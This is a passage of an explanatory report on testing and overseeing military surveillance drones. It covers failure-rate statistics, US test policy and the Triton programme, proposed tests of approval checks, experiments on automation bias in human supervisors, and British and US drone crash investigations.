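- **Software updates.** A new version may contain a new error. If the imaginary fleet of 16 aircraft received an update every three months, each version would fly about 4,000 hours. Without a failure, those hours would show only a rate below about 1 in 1,300. Engineers can carry over older hours if they can show that the update does not affect the function in question, but this is hard to show for a retrained image-recognition model.
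- **Changed sensors.** A tracker tested with a daylight camera may confuse people when it receives thermal images, even if its code is the same.
- **New terrain.** If only 300 of 30,000 clean hours took place over snow, the bound for snow is 1 in 100 hours. Hours over the same valley in the same month are also less independent than the formula assumes.

The calculation is also weak for surveillance because it counts only the failures that somebody notices. A crash is hard to miss, but an hour in which the drone followed the wrong man may be recorded as free of failures. The more often this happens, the more the record overstates the drone's performance.

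### American tests of AI-enabled drones

US test policy has a broader scope than Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since 9 December 2024, applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems whether or not they are weapons, so it can cover an unarmed surveillance drone. It comes from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the testing of major military systems independently of the services that buy them.

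Under the manual, testers must keep a separate set of data that the developers never see. It should resemble real operations but also include unfamiliar examples. Two of the measures are precision, the share of the software's positive labels that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it finds. If software labels 50 objects near the village as people and 40 of them are people, its precision is 80%. If 80 people were there, its recall is 50%.

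Testers must also examine how people and the machine work together, including whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions and notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. A companion guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), calls for tests of "calibrated trust", which means trust that matches the system's actual reliability.

The list of human-machine measures does not include whether the right person approved an action or whether the right people were notified. The closest measure is how often the system performs tasks that nobody intended. A tester could count unapproved tracking as an unintended task, but only if someone had already specified what approval the drone needed.

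The manual deals fairly well with systems that change. Test plans must identify which results need rechecking after new sensors or data arrive, and testers must support monitoring after the system enters service. The manual's largest gap is that it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. It would therefore not cover drone software that describes video in written sentences.

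### Triton's test record

The US Navy's MQ-4C Triton, a large unarmed drone for watching the sea, has an unusually long public test record. An early assessment took about 60 flight hours, according to Shephard Media's *Triton completes operational assessment*. DOT&E reported in 2016 that Triton could detect and classify ships from farther away than the Navy required, and that its crews could send video to another station. But the crews had poor control of the camera, and the drone could not keep a safe distance from other aircraft by itself.

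In the next assessment, the Navy made five flights totalling 58.6 hours between July 2018 and May 2019, according to DOT&E's *MQ-4C* entry for fiscal year 2019. Poor reliability, immature systems and bad weather prevented the Navy from finishing the test as planned. Even with no failures, 58.6 hours of flight would have shown only that the failure rate was below about one per 20 hours.

The Navy declared Triton operational in July 2023 without completing the full operational test that normally informs such a decision. DOT&E reported in March 2026 that this test had still not begun, although the Navy had since fielded five newer configurations. A DoD Office of Inspector General audit (2025) found that the programme office had not corrected faults that prevented the test. By March 2025 the Navy had received 20 of its 27 planned aircraft.

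Navy officials argued that waiting for full results could delay a capability the fleet needed, according to Aviation Today (2025). The Navy had already spent $83 million upgrading two aircraft to the latest version, and the auditors expected further costs to correct the faults. Early use gave the Navy some surveillance sooner, but required it to pay for changes to aircraft it had already accepted.

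More importantly for oversight, DOT&E reported in 2023 that the Navy could not extract every type of data from Minotaur, the system operators use to control Triton's sensors and view the results. An investigator might need such data to find out who pointed the camera at a particular boat, and when. DOT&E's *MQ-4C* entry for fiscal year 2024 adds that the Navy had not fully carried out its plan for tasking the drone and for processing and distributing what it collected.

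### Testing approval and notice

A test of authorisation would deliberately create situations in which the drone should not act. DoD Manual 5000.101 already describes "negative testing", in which testers give software invalid or unexpected inputs. A missing approval is such an input. The coastal simulation described earlier included refusals, but a test for the village road would use the real drone and a real team leader:

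| Condition | What testers do | Correct result | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld approval | The leader refuses a request to follow a man, or never answers | The camera stays on the road | Any time spent following him, including by joystick |
| Late approval | The leader approves after the request has expired and the man has walked into a crowd | The drone waits for a new request | Whether it starts following anyone, and whom |
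| Broken link | Testers cut the link just after approval | Tracking stops when the approval expires, and the operator receives an alert | Time spent following him after expiry, and time until the alert |
| Wrong recipient | A tester enters the address of a unit with no right to the video | The software blocks the transfer and warns the sender | How much video arrives, and whether anyone reports it |

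Testers would have to mix these cases with valid requests, because otherwise a drone that never followed anyone would pass the first three tests. They would also have to measure how long valid approvals take, since teams will look for a way around the check if they regularly lose the lorry while waiting for approval.

Testers should measure notification separately, because a message may leave the drone but sit unread at headquarters. They should record when a person opened it and ask what that person understood. In the broken-link test, any report meant for headquarters should arrive once the connection returns, marked with the times of both the event and the report's arrival. Without both times, an auditor could think a decision was made late when only the report of it was delayed.

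These tests need far fewer flight hours than a test of crash rates, because testers can create the dangerous moment on demand. The 3/n rule also works for trials. If testers withhold approval in 300 independent trials and the drone never starts tracking, the failure rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. A simulator could run most of those trials in a few days. But 300 copies of the same scene are not independent, so testers would have to vary the light, the number of people and the timing. They would also need many team leaders, because results from one careful leader show little about how others would handle the requests.

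### Fewer testers and faster fielding

The Pentagon has cut staff at the office that might demand such tests. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people before the order. Hegseth argued that it did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year.

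The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects of staffing cuts at the weapons-testing office in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 in a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. It oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025, though staffing was only one of several reasons for that reduction.

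Some of the remaining staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, which they thought made it more likely that troops would receive systems with undocumented faults. They also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition". Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to expand its oversight of that route. GAO's evidence here is largely staff describing their own workload, and they have an interest in a larger office, but the loss of posts is documented.

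The Pentagon wants to judge autonomous systems more by how they perform in the field. Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to speed up their adoption and prepare the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. In a letter of 19 October, two of its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The military will choose which ones to buy in quantity based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. MeriTalk notes that the letter gives no start date for operational testing.

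West and Strasiser have a point about written requirements, since a drone can meet every one and still be useless to a tired crew in the rain. Even GAO, in another report, recommends testing in repeated rounds with continuing feedback from users, and the department fully accepted seven of its 13 recommendations. CNAS (2025), a Washington policy institute, similarly wants testers and operators to keep revising their measures, because good technical scores may not mean good results in operations. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the test office's plans to collect data from early versions in use. A fielded fleet also flies in places and accumulates hours that no test range can match.

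User feedback works best for problems that bother the user. A crew will complain about a blurred picture or a battery that dies early, but it has little reason to complain that the tracker starts too easily, and a person followed by mistake has no way to send feedback. In a competition judged by how many smugglers each team finds, a drone that follows anyone after one tap might beat one that waits for the leader's approval, unless the judges also count unapproved tracking.

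For small drones, the services should probably divide the tests. They could field the aircraft and camera early, within a limited area, and improve them from crews' reports, since a light drone does limited damage when it crashes. But they should test the approval check, the alerts and the log before release and after every relevant update, because feedback from the field is of little use if the log is wrong. The delay would be short if simulators ran most of the trials automatically.

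National Law Review identifies a single task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. The task force's officers would be testing equipment that they are also responsible for getting to the troops, so the tests would not be independent. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous reconnaissance and surveillance systems by fiscal year 2028, which leaves little time to rebuild an independent test staff.

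## Experiments with people who supervise drones

A log can show that a team leader approved a request to follow someone, but not whether the leader would have refused a bad request. To test this, researchers give people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often they reject the wrong advice. Most of these experiments used students, cadets or members of the public instead of drone crews, so they are better evidence of how people fail at such checks than of how often drone crews fail.

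### What an approval is worth

Two rates describe how well someone checks requests: the share of wrong requests they refuse and the share of sound requests they refuse by mistake. Someone who approves everything scores zero on both.

Suppose the tracker on the village road asks 100 times to follow someone, and 20 of those requests concern the wrong person. The team leader is too busy to answer 20 requests, 4 of them wrong. Of the 80 that the leader considers, the leader refuses half of the 16 wrong ones and an eighth of the 64 sound ones. The result depends on what the drone does with the unanswered requests:

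| Arrangement | People followed wrongly | People followed rightly |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 | 80 |
| Management by consent | 8 | 56 |
| Management by exception | 12 | 72 |
| Consent, with a leader who approves every request considered | 16 | 64 |

Under management by consent, the drone does not act on requests that go unanswered. Compared with management by exception, this spares 4 people from mistaken pursuit but loses 16 justified pursuits. Which method is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The difference between their results grows as the leader gets busier.

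In the last row, the leader approves every request out of habit. One in five pursuits is wrong, the same rate as with no check, although every pursuit in the log has a valid approval. An auditor who counted approvals would rate this leader above one who refused some requests.

The refusal rates in this example are invented. Real rates depend on the workload, the picture and the person, and experiments have examined all three.

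### How many drones one person can supervise

A common estimate of how many drones one person can handle uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone can work alone before it needs attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator takes to give it that attention. While one drone works alone, the operator can attend to NT/IT others. Adding the first drone gives the "fan-out":

fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

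If each drone can patrol its stretch of road for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can supervise 5/1 + 1 = 6 drones.

Now suppose that each interaction includes a request to the team leader, and the operator waits for the answer before turning to another drone. The wait, W, makes every interaction longer, so the fan-out falls to NT/(IT + W) + 1:

| Wait for approval | Calculation | Drones per operator |
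|---|---|---|
| None | 5/1 + 1 = 6 | 6 |
| 30 seconds | 5/1.5 + 1 ≈ 4.3 | 4 |
| 1 minute | 5/2 + 1 = 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 minutes | 5/5 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

The operator could instead use a one-minute wait to attend to other drones, and so supervise seven. But each drone would then wait one minute in every seven for an answer, so the seven would do only the work of six.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that predictions of how many drones one person can control must include waiting times, partly because long waits could make the whole system fail. Waits could easily build up when requests need the leader's decision. Three operators with six drones each would send the leader three requests a minute, leaving 20 seconds for each decision and no time for anything else.

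Requests also tend to arrive in bunches. Let λ be the number of requests that arrive per minute and μ the number that the leader can decide per minute. If requests arrive at random and the time for each decision varies exponentially, queueing theory gives an average wait of

(λ/μ)/(μ − λ) minutes

before the leader even looks at a request. A leader who needs 30 seconds per decision has μ = 2. With one request a minute, the average wait is half a minute. With 1.8 requests a minute, it is four and a half minutes, by which time the lorry has left the road.

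The leader can shorten the queue by deciding faster, and the fastest way to decide is to approve without looking. This would count as an improvement under the fan-out formula, which has no term for the quality of a decision.

### One commander and a hundred robots

A field exercise in November 2021 seems to contradict these small numbers. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for teams to build swarms of cheap drones and ground robots and test them at army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Julie Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier research, by contrast, had tended to find that the operator's workload grew with the number of ground robots and that performance often suffered.

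The two people who commanded the swarm had helped to build it and had worked on the project since 2017. They worked from a room at Fort Campbell where they could not see the robots, wearing virtual reality headsets and directing the swarm on a three-dimensional map. Their missions were to search a mock town, find a "high-value target" and secure it. On one shift, the commander had 91 physical vehicles, then added 30 simulated ones. The largest swarm had 140 physical and 60 simulated vehicles, and the two commanders ran that shift together.

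The fan-out formula shows why nobody could have managed each vehicle separately. If each vehicle needed ten seconds of attention at a time, a commander of 100 vehicles would have to leave each one to work alone for 99 × 10 = 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes, between turns. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so the commander could have attended to each drone about once per flight.

The commanders mostly gave orders to groups of vehicles. They started each phase of a prepared mission plan with a signal, and could ask for surveillance of a building without naming any vehicles. The software chose suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own path. If one got stuck, it tried to free itself before the commander intervened. This was close to management by consent for mission phases and management by exception for each vehicle's movements.

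Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 reached that level, about 3%. The average hides some hard moments:

- On the day important visitors came to watch, the commander was overloaded in 16% of estimates during the first 35 minutes.
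- The longest unbroken overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, later on the same shift. The commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

Giving orders to a swarm may be easy, but finding out what it is doing can take all of a person's attention. The second task matters more for oversight, because a supervisor needs to know what the swarm is doing before stopping anything.

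The 3% figure is also less reliable than the number of estimates suggests. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average value for visual workload from an existing model. The estimates would therefore have missed any sudden burst of visual effort. Watching pictures is most of what a surveillance operator does, and one commander rated vision as the largest part of the work. The noise meter also failed during every shift. On the other hand, stress raises heart rate and breathing, so some of the apparent overload on the visitors' day was probably nerves.

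The commanders did not have to identify anyone, because printed tags on boxes and walls represented civilians, enemies and bombs, and the robots looked up each tag's number in a table. Other people changed batteries and acted as safety spotters. The exercise shows that a highly practised developer can direct about 100 robots through a mission, but it does not show that the same person could consider 100 requests to follow a stranger.

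### Giving way to a machine's label

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a person considers each case but the machine disagrees. The participants were 135 university students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online, none of whom took part as trained operators.

Each participant completed 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission. In every round, eight aerial pictures of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its answer, the participant answered again, and then the participant either fired a missile or withdrew. The robot had said when introducing itself that it could make mistakes. Its answers were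 random, and it disagreed with the participant half of the time, whether or not the participant was right.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online group would have done better by tossing a coin.

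Some of this deference was reasonable. Participants saw the picture only briefly, could not look at it again, and never learned whether their earlier answers had been right. If they thought the robot was about as good as they were, they had no reason to prefer either answer when the two disagreed. But the online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale), although they had seen no evidence that it was.

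Drone operators read a label on a tablet rather than listen to a talking robot. The online experiment therefore also tested a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. People changed their answers in 65% of disagreements with the plain machine, compared with 68% for the humanlike robot, so a written label appears to be nearly as persuasive.

Participants deferred to the machine less readily when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies, which suggests that they were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. That reluctance might protect people less from surveillance. Following the wrong man for ten minutes seems a small mistake to the leader approving it, who may therefore accept the machine's assessment more readily.

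Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real military identification, and they call for tests with soldiers and police. Their result applies best to a leader who gets only a glimpse and cannot check it, such as one who receives a single blurred thermal image labelled "armed".

### When people can check the advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, again not trained operators, on a task that let them check the advice they received. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its tail, the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips. After five practice rounds they had ten real ones, with parts of the aircraft hidden and either 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers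 described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, which here means following the AI when they should not have. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it, and the bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. The evidence on the most knowledgeable group is thin, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of very short training courses, which may give a team leader just enough knowledge to trust the tracker too much.

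*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets are future officers with some military training, but they are not drone operators.

In the easier rounds, where every participant could see enough to check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to be shares of all the rounds with AI advice, half of which was correct. In the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Both are far below Holbrook's 58% and 67%, though those figures cover only cases where the robot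 disagreed. Being able to check the picture probably explains much of the difference.

Military education may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment could not establish this. The cadets also scored 77% in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public. The statistical model adjusts for that difference, but not for every other way in which people who choose an army career differ from the public. The public also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets answered three years later.

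Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. The 702 members of the public played 3,510 easy rounds, and about 45% of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 1,580 easy rounds would have included it. The analysis covers 1,592, which is nearly the same number. Participants who answered correctly and kept their answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The true rate of unjustified distrust could therefore be much lower than 45%.

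### Soldiers, search tools and time pressure

Identifying a target often involves reports as well as pictures. Headquarters might ask an AI tool for information about the lorry from earlier reports. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 29 serving German soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had a tool that answered questions, summarised articles and highlighted names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. The researchers marked the answers against those of seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took almost four hours on average.

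Borghoff and colleagues, who built the coastal simulation, describe the participants as military intelligence analysts. But according to the study itself, most were students on a master's course in intelligence, and they were not experts in military analysis.

The soldiers with AI scored higher overall, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. The gain came mainly from short factual questions, such as how many people were injured. The AI made no clear difference on questions that needed an argument. The soldiers who had it were no more confident in their judgements than those who did not.

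For two trick questions, the AI search found passages that seemed to fit and gave wrong answers. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the right answer was "none". In surveillance, a tool with this fault might produce a name when an officer asks which villager owns the lorry, even if the files contain no such information. Language models have improved a great deal since this test, but leading ones still differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the answer.

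Time pressure seems to make AI errors harder to spot. In *Under pressure* (2026), as Borghoff and colleagues summarise it, Hermanns and Teubner found that people short of time relied more on mental shortcuts when judging AI answers and became worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones, particularly when the task was complex or the AI unreliable. If that also holds for drone crews, AI helps a hurried team with easy facts, but the team is less able to catch the AI's errors.

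### Do the remedies work?

**Training.** The comparison between cadets and the public is encouraging, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so their training may not explain the difference. A proper test would give a randomly chosen half of a group of drone crews a course on the tracker's typical mistakes, then compare how many wrong requests each half refused. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend training, better design and better procedures on the basis of accidents with cars, airliners and air-defence systems. These accidents help to show where people went wrong, but not how much a course would have helped.

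The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the machine adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The description made almost no difference to members of the public. So a warning about reliability can influence people, at least those who know what testing means. It could not improve their accuracy in this experiment, because "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. On a real drone, a warning would help only if it matched the software's actual error rate in the conditions of that flight, such as at night, over a particular road and with a particular camera. The experiment did not include a confidence score for each picture, which is different from a description of past testing.

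The EU's rule that two people must separately verify a face match relies on the second person catching what the first one misses. If each reviewer had an 18% chance of giving way to wrong advice, and their errors were independent, both would do so in about 3% of cases (0.18 × 0.18), or 0.6% if each had an 8% chance. But two people looking at the same poor picture will often make the same mistake, and the second may also defer to the first. In the aircraft experiments, both cadets and the matched public changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. The second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing either the first reviewer's answer or the machine's label. None of these experiments measured how much a second reviewer helps.

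Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive a machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and others in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. In Holbrook's own research, however, participants could take as long as they liked over the final picture and had to commit to an answer before they received the robot's advice, yet most still changed their answer when the advice differed. More time is useful only if people can do something with it, so a team leader who must wait ten seconds should be able to replay the video, zoom in or ask the operator what led to the request.

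A pause before approval also uses up time while the evidence is still fresh. The pause might work better a minute after tracking starts, when the leader can judge from a minute of video.

### Long, dull watches

The aircraft survey took the cadets a median of 12 minutes, Holbrook's participants made 12 decisions, and the German soldiers worked for half an hour. Drone crews, by contrast, may watch a road all night without seeing anything of military interest. Long watches also preceded the mistaken American air strikes in Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021.

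The Fort Campbell shifts were longer, at up to three and a half hours, but busy. No workload estimate fell into the range the researchers called underload, in which people perform badly because they have too little to do. The average they used for visual work could have hidden such periods, but a mission to search a town with dozens of robots was unlikely to produce many. Even so, the commander on the visitors' day rated their own fatigue at 18 out of 100 at the start and 67 two hours later.

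In short experiments, the automation also makes far more mistakes than a useful tracker would. When half of the advice is wrong, an attentive person has many chances to become suspicious, whereas an operator whose tracker is right 49 times out of 50 has good reason to trust it and little practice at rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Operators could therefore defer to a good tracker on a quiet road more often than participants did in the laboratory. They could also defer less often, since trained crews know their equipment and can look again.

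The participants in these experiments could make the mistake of following bad advice, but not of overlooking something because the machine had not flagged it. The tracker watching the road may fail to mark a man carrying a rifle, and an operator who has learned to wait for its alerts may not look for him. This is more a failure of surveillance than of authorisation, but the same habit also affects oversight. If the software starts to follow someone without raising an alert, a supervisor who relies on alerts will not ask who approved it.

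A realistic experiment would put working crews on six-hour night watches, some under management by consent and others under management by exception, but it would require many watches. Suppose the tracker makes ten requests per watch and one request in 50 is wrong, which averages one wrong request every five watches. To estimate the share of wrong requests that leaders refuse, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, researchers would need up to 96 wrong requests, or about 480 watches, for each arrangement. They could plant extra wrong requests to save time. But if crews learn that some requests are tests, they will probably look harder than they would on an ordinary night, so the planted requests would have to be rare and hard to distinguish from real ones.

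## Accident and incident investigations

Accident investigators study crews at work and can often establish what each person knew at the time from flight data, voice recordings and interviews. Their reports on surveillance drones mostly concern crashes and contain little about privacy. But a crash tests some of the same arrangements as the pursuit of a suspect, including who approves the flight, who supervises it and who needs to know when it goes wrong.

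In the British Army's Watchkeeper force, an authorising officer approves launches, whereas the American policies described earlier do not specify who does. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) defines authorisation as approval that an empowered person gives an individual and records. By 2018 the Army had lost five of its 54 Watchkeepers, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*, so investigators have had several chances to examine how such approval works in practice.

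### Three attempts to land in fog

Watchkeeper weighs up to 500 kg and takes off and lands by itself. Its crew send it commands from a container on the ground but cannot move its control surfaces directly. On 2 November 2015, Watchkeeper WK006 crashed at Boscombe Down, an airfield in Wiltshire. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) reconstructs the flight from computer records, voice recordings and interviews.

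The flight was meant to train a newly qualified pilot and payload operator under an experienced captain. Forecasters expected fog and low cloud. The captain and the authorising officer saw this as a chance to show the new crew how the system worked in bad weather, and the officer authorised the flight after a briefing. Visibility at take-off was 150 metres.

When the crew brought the drone back that afternoon, the radar that normally guides its landing was out of order, so the drone relied on satellite navigation. It also had two laser altimeters, which measure height above the ground over short distances. The computer switched them on about 110 metres up, although their effective range is at most 50 metres. Their light reflected off cloud just below the drone, and the altimeters gave heights of less than one metre.

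A reading under one metre made the computer start checking for touchdown. It did this from the drone's motion rather than from a switch on the wheels. Let a be the change in vertical acceleration, in metres per second squared, and q the rate at which the nose rises, in degrees per second. The computer registered a touchdown if

a − q > 7

for a tenth of a second. In a real landing, the jolt of the main wheels makes a positive and the nose coming down makes q negative, so a − q rises sharply. But WK006 also had to drop its nose to join its descent path, at up to 12 degrees per second. If a was −4 at that moment, a − q was −4 + 12 = 8, which was enough to register a touchdown in mid-air.

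As a safeguard against such errors, the computer aborted the landing if the drone was not rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds. It did so on the first two approaches. The crew had already disabled another safeguard, which aborts a landing when the drone seems too close to the ground, because this was the procedure for low cloud on their reference cards.

After the second abort, the crew discussed the problem with the authorising officer and agreed to select "Master Override", according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016). This setting disables every automatic abort, although the crew can still abort manually. The third approach went as follows:

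| Time | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46 | 110 m | The altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres |
| 15:49:47 | Just over 100 m | The computer registers a touchdown and then a bounce |
| 15:49:49 | 99 m | The 2.8 seconds run out, the override prevents an abort, and the computer records the drone as on the ground |
| 15:50:25 | 41 m | The altimeters disagree, and the override prevents another abort |
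| 15:50:46 | 7 m | The computer starts its routine for a drone that has landed, which pushes the nose down |
| 15:50:48 | 0 m | The drone hits the runway at an angle of 35 degrees |

The crash injured nobody but damaged the drone beyond economical repair. The inquiry attributed the crash to the use of laser readings at that height, the cloud, and flawed software logic. It also found that flying when forecasters expected low cloud made the accident more likely. It recommended changing the software so that it could not register a touchdown in the air, reviewing the risks of false laser readings, and advising crews on routes that avoid the sudden drop of the nose.

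The flight had a valid authorisation, and the officer who gave it had 435 hours of live flying on Watchkeeper, compared with the captain's 92. But he had little basis for judging the riskiest decision of the day. The Defence Safety Authority (2016) found that because he did not put on a headset, he could not fully discuss the problem or assess the crew's plan. He had attended the standard course for flight authorisers but not the artillery's own briefing day, and investigators found no sign of further training for the role.

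The crew could have waited for better weather. The captain reported feeling pressure to land within the crew's duty period, although about three hours of it remained. The drone had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had used less than five hours' worth. Waiting was also risky, because darkness was 90 minutes away and the crew were not used to landing at night. But the voice recording contains no discussion of waiting for a gap in the cloud, and nobody asked the forecasters for an update.

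The caution that had accompanied the first two aborts appeared again on the crew's display almost a minute before the crash, when they could still have aborted manually. They had selected the override to land despite that caution, so its return probably gave them little reason to stop. A known fault had also swapped the functions of two overrides, so someone who approved one by name would have approved the other.

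Oversight of the fleet had also failed over the longer term. A year earlier, another Watchkeeper, WK031, had crashed on approach to West Wales Airport after its system wrongly registered a landing, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 181240*, a user-edited database entry, states that the civilian crew had also selected Master Override in worsening weather. The errors were not identical, because WK031's computer started checking for touchdown at 20 metres.

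The Military Aviation Authority issued safety advice in February 2015. The Army resumed flying Watchkeeper in March, and the manufacturer, Thales, wrote a note on possible modifications in June. Yet in November the software could still register a touchdown in mid-air. After the second crash, the head of the Defence Safety Authority said that the Army should stop considering Watchkeeper an "all-weather" aircraft, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’*.

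### An engine cut during a go-around

The drone WK050 crashed on 13 June 2018 after its computer failed to register that it had landed at West Wales Airport. It had touched down beyond the planned point. As it approached the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing and increased engine power for another attempt. The drone had climbed to 12 metres when the pilot cut the engine. It glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond the planned landing point.

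UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* quotes the official finding that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident". If the pilot had left the engine running, the drone would have completed its go-around and the crew could have tried to land again. It crashed less than a mile from a school that was holding a sports day.

Cutting the engine caused the crash, but the pilot had only seconds to decide. A drone that climbs away over the end of a runway when it should have stopped may look out of control, and a pilot might reasonably think that cutting the engine would limit the danger.

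On WK006 the crew prevented the computer from going around, and on WK050 the pilot interrupted a go-around. Trusting the automation would have been better in both cases, but it would be a poor general rule because the computer was wrong on both flights about whether the drone had landed. A prominent display showing whether the computer has the drone recorded as flying or landed might be more useful. It would have given the crew of WK006 almost a minute to notice that the computer had recorded the drone as landed while it was still above the trees.

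### Telling investigators and telling the public

Investigators learned of Watchkeeper crashes much sooner than the public did. They reached WK006 about three hours after it crashed. When WK043 fell into the sea off Wales on 24 March 2017, the Defence Safety Authority ordered an inquiry within two weeks and copied the order to the defence secretary's office. But The Register reported in *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017) that the public did not learn of this crash, or of another seven weeks earlier, until September, through an admiral's chance remark.

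Software problems and inadequate training contributed to the loss of WK043, according to the Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*. In Janes, Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" and for giving its crews too much complexity to deal with.

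The WK050 report became public through a freedom of information request made a year after the crash. In its reply, the Ministry of Defence (2019) said it had removed personal data, details that could harm relations with allies, and a contractor's technical information. Those may be good reasons to withhold parts of a report, but they hardly justify failing to announce the crash, since saying that a drone had fallen into the sea during training would have revealed little about how it worked.

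### A fuel lever near Nogales

The first drone accident that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated happened during a border patrol flight in Arizona. The investigation led to 22 safety recommendations, 17 of which went to US Customs and Border Protection, the agency that owned the drone (NTSB, 2007).

The aircraft was a Predator B, a surveillance drone with a 66-foot wingspan. A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it from one console, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the one beside it. The consoles looked nearly identical, and either could control the aircraft. A lever on the pilot's console controlled the engine's fuel supply. The matching lever on the camera operator's console adjusted the camera's iris. Its middle position locked the iris, but shut off the fuel if control of the aircraft was switched to that console.

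Early on 25 April 2006, the pilot's console froze. He switched control to the other console without using the checklist, which would have told him to match the levers on the two consoles first. The lever on the second console, which had been controlling the camera, was in its usual middle position, so the engine stopped when he switched.

The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main view was not showing engine data, and the system used the same tone for every kind of fault. Investigators found that the second console was working and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem. The drone crashed at about 03:50 within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, injuring nobody.

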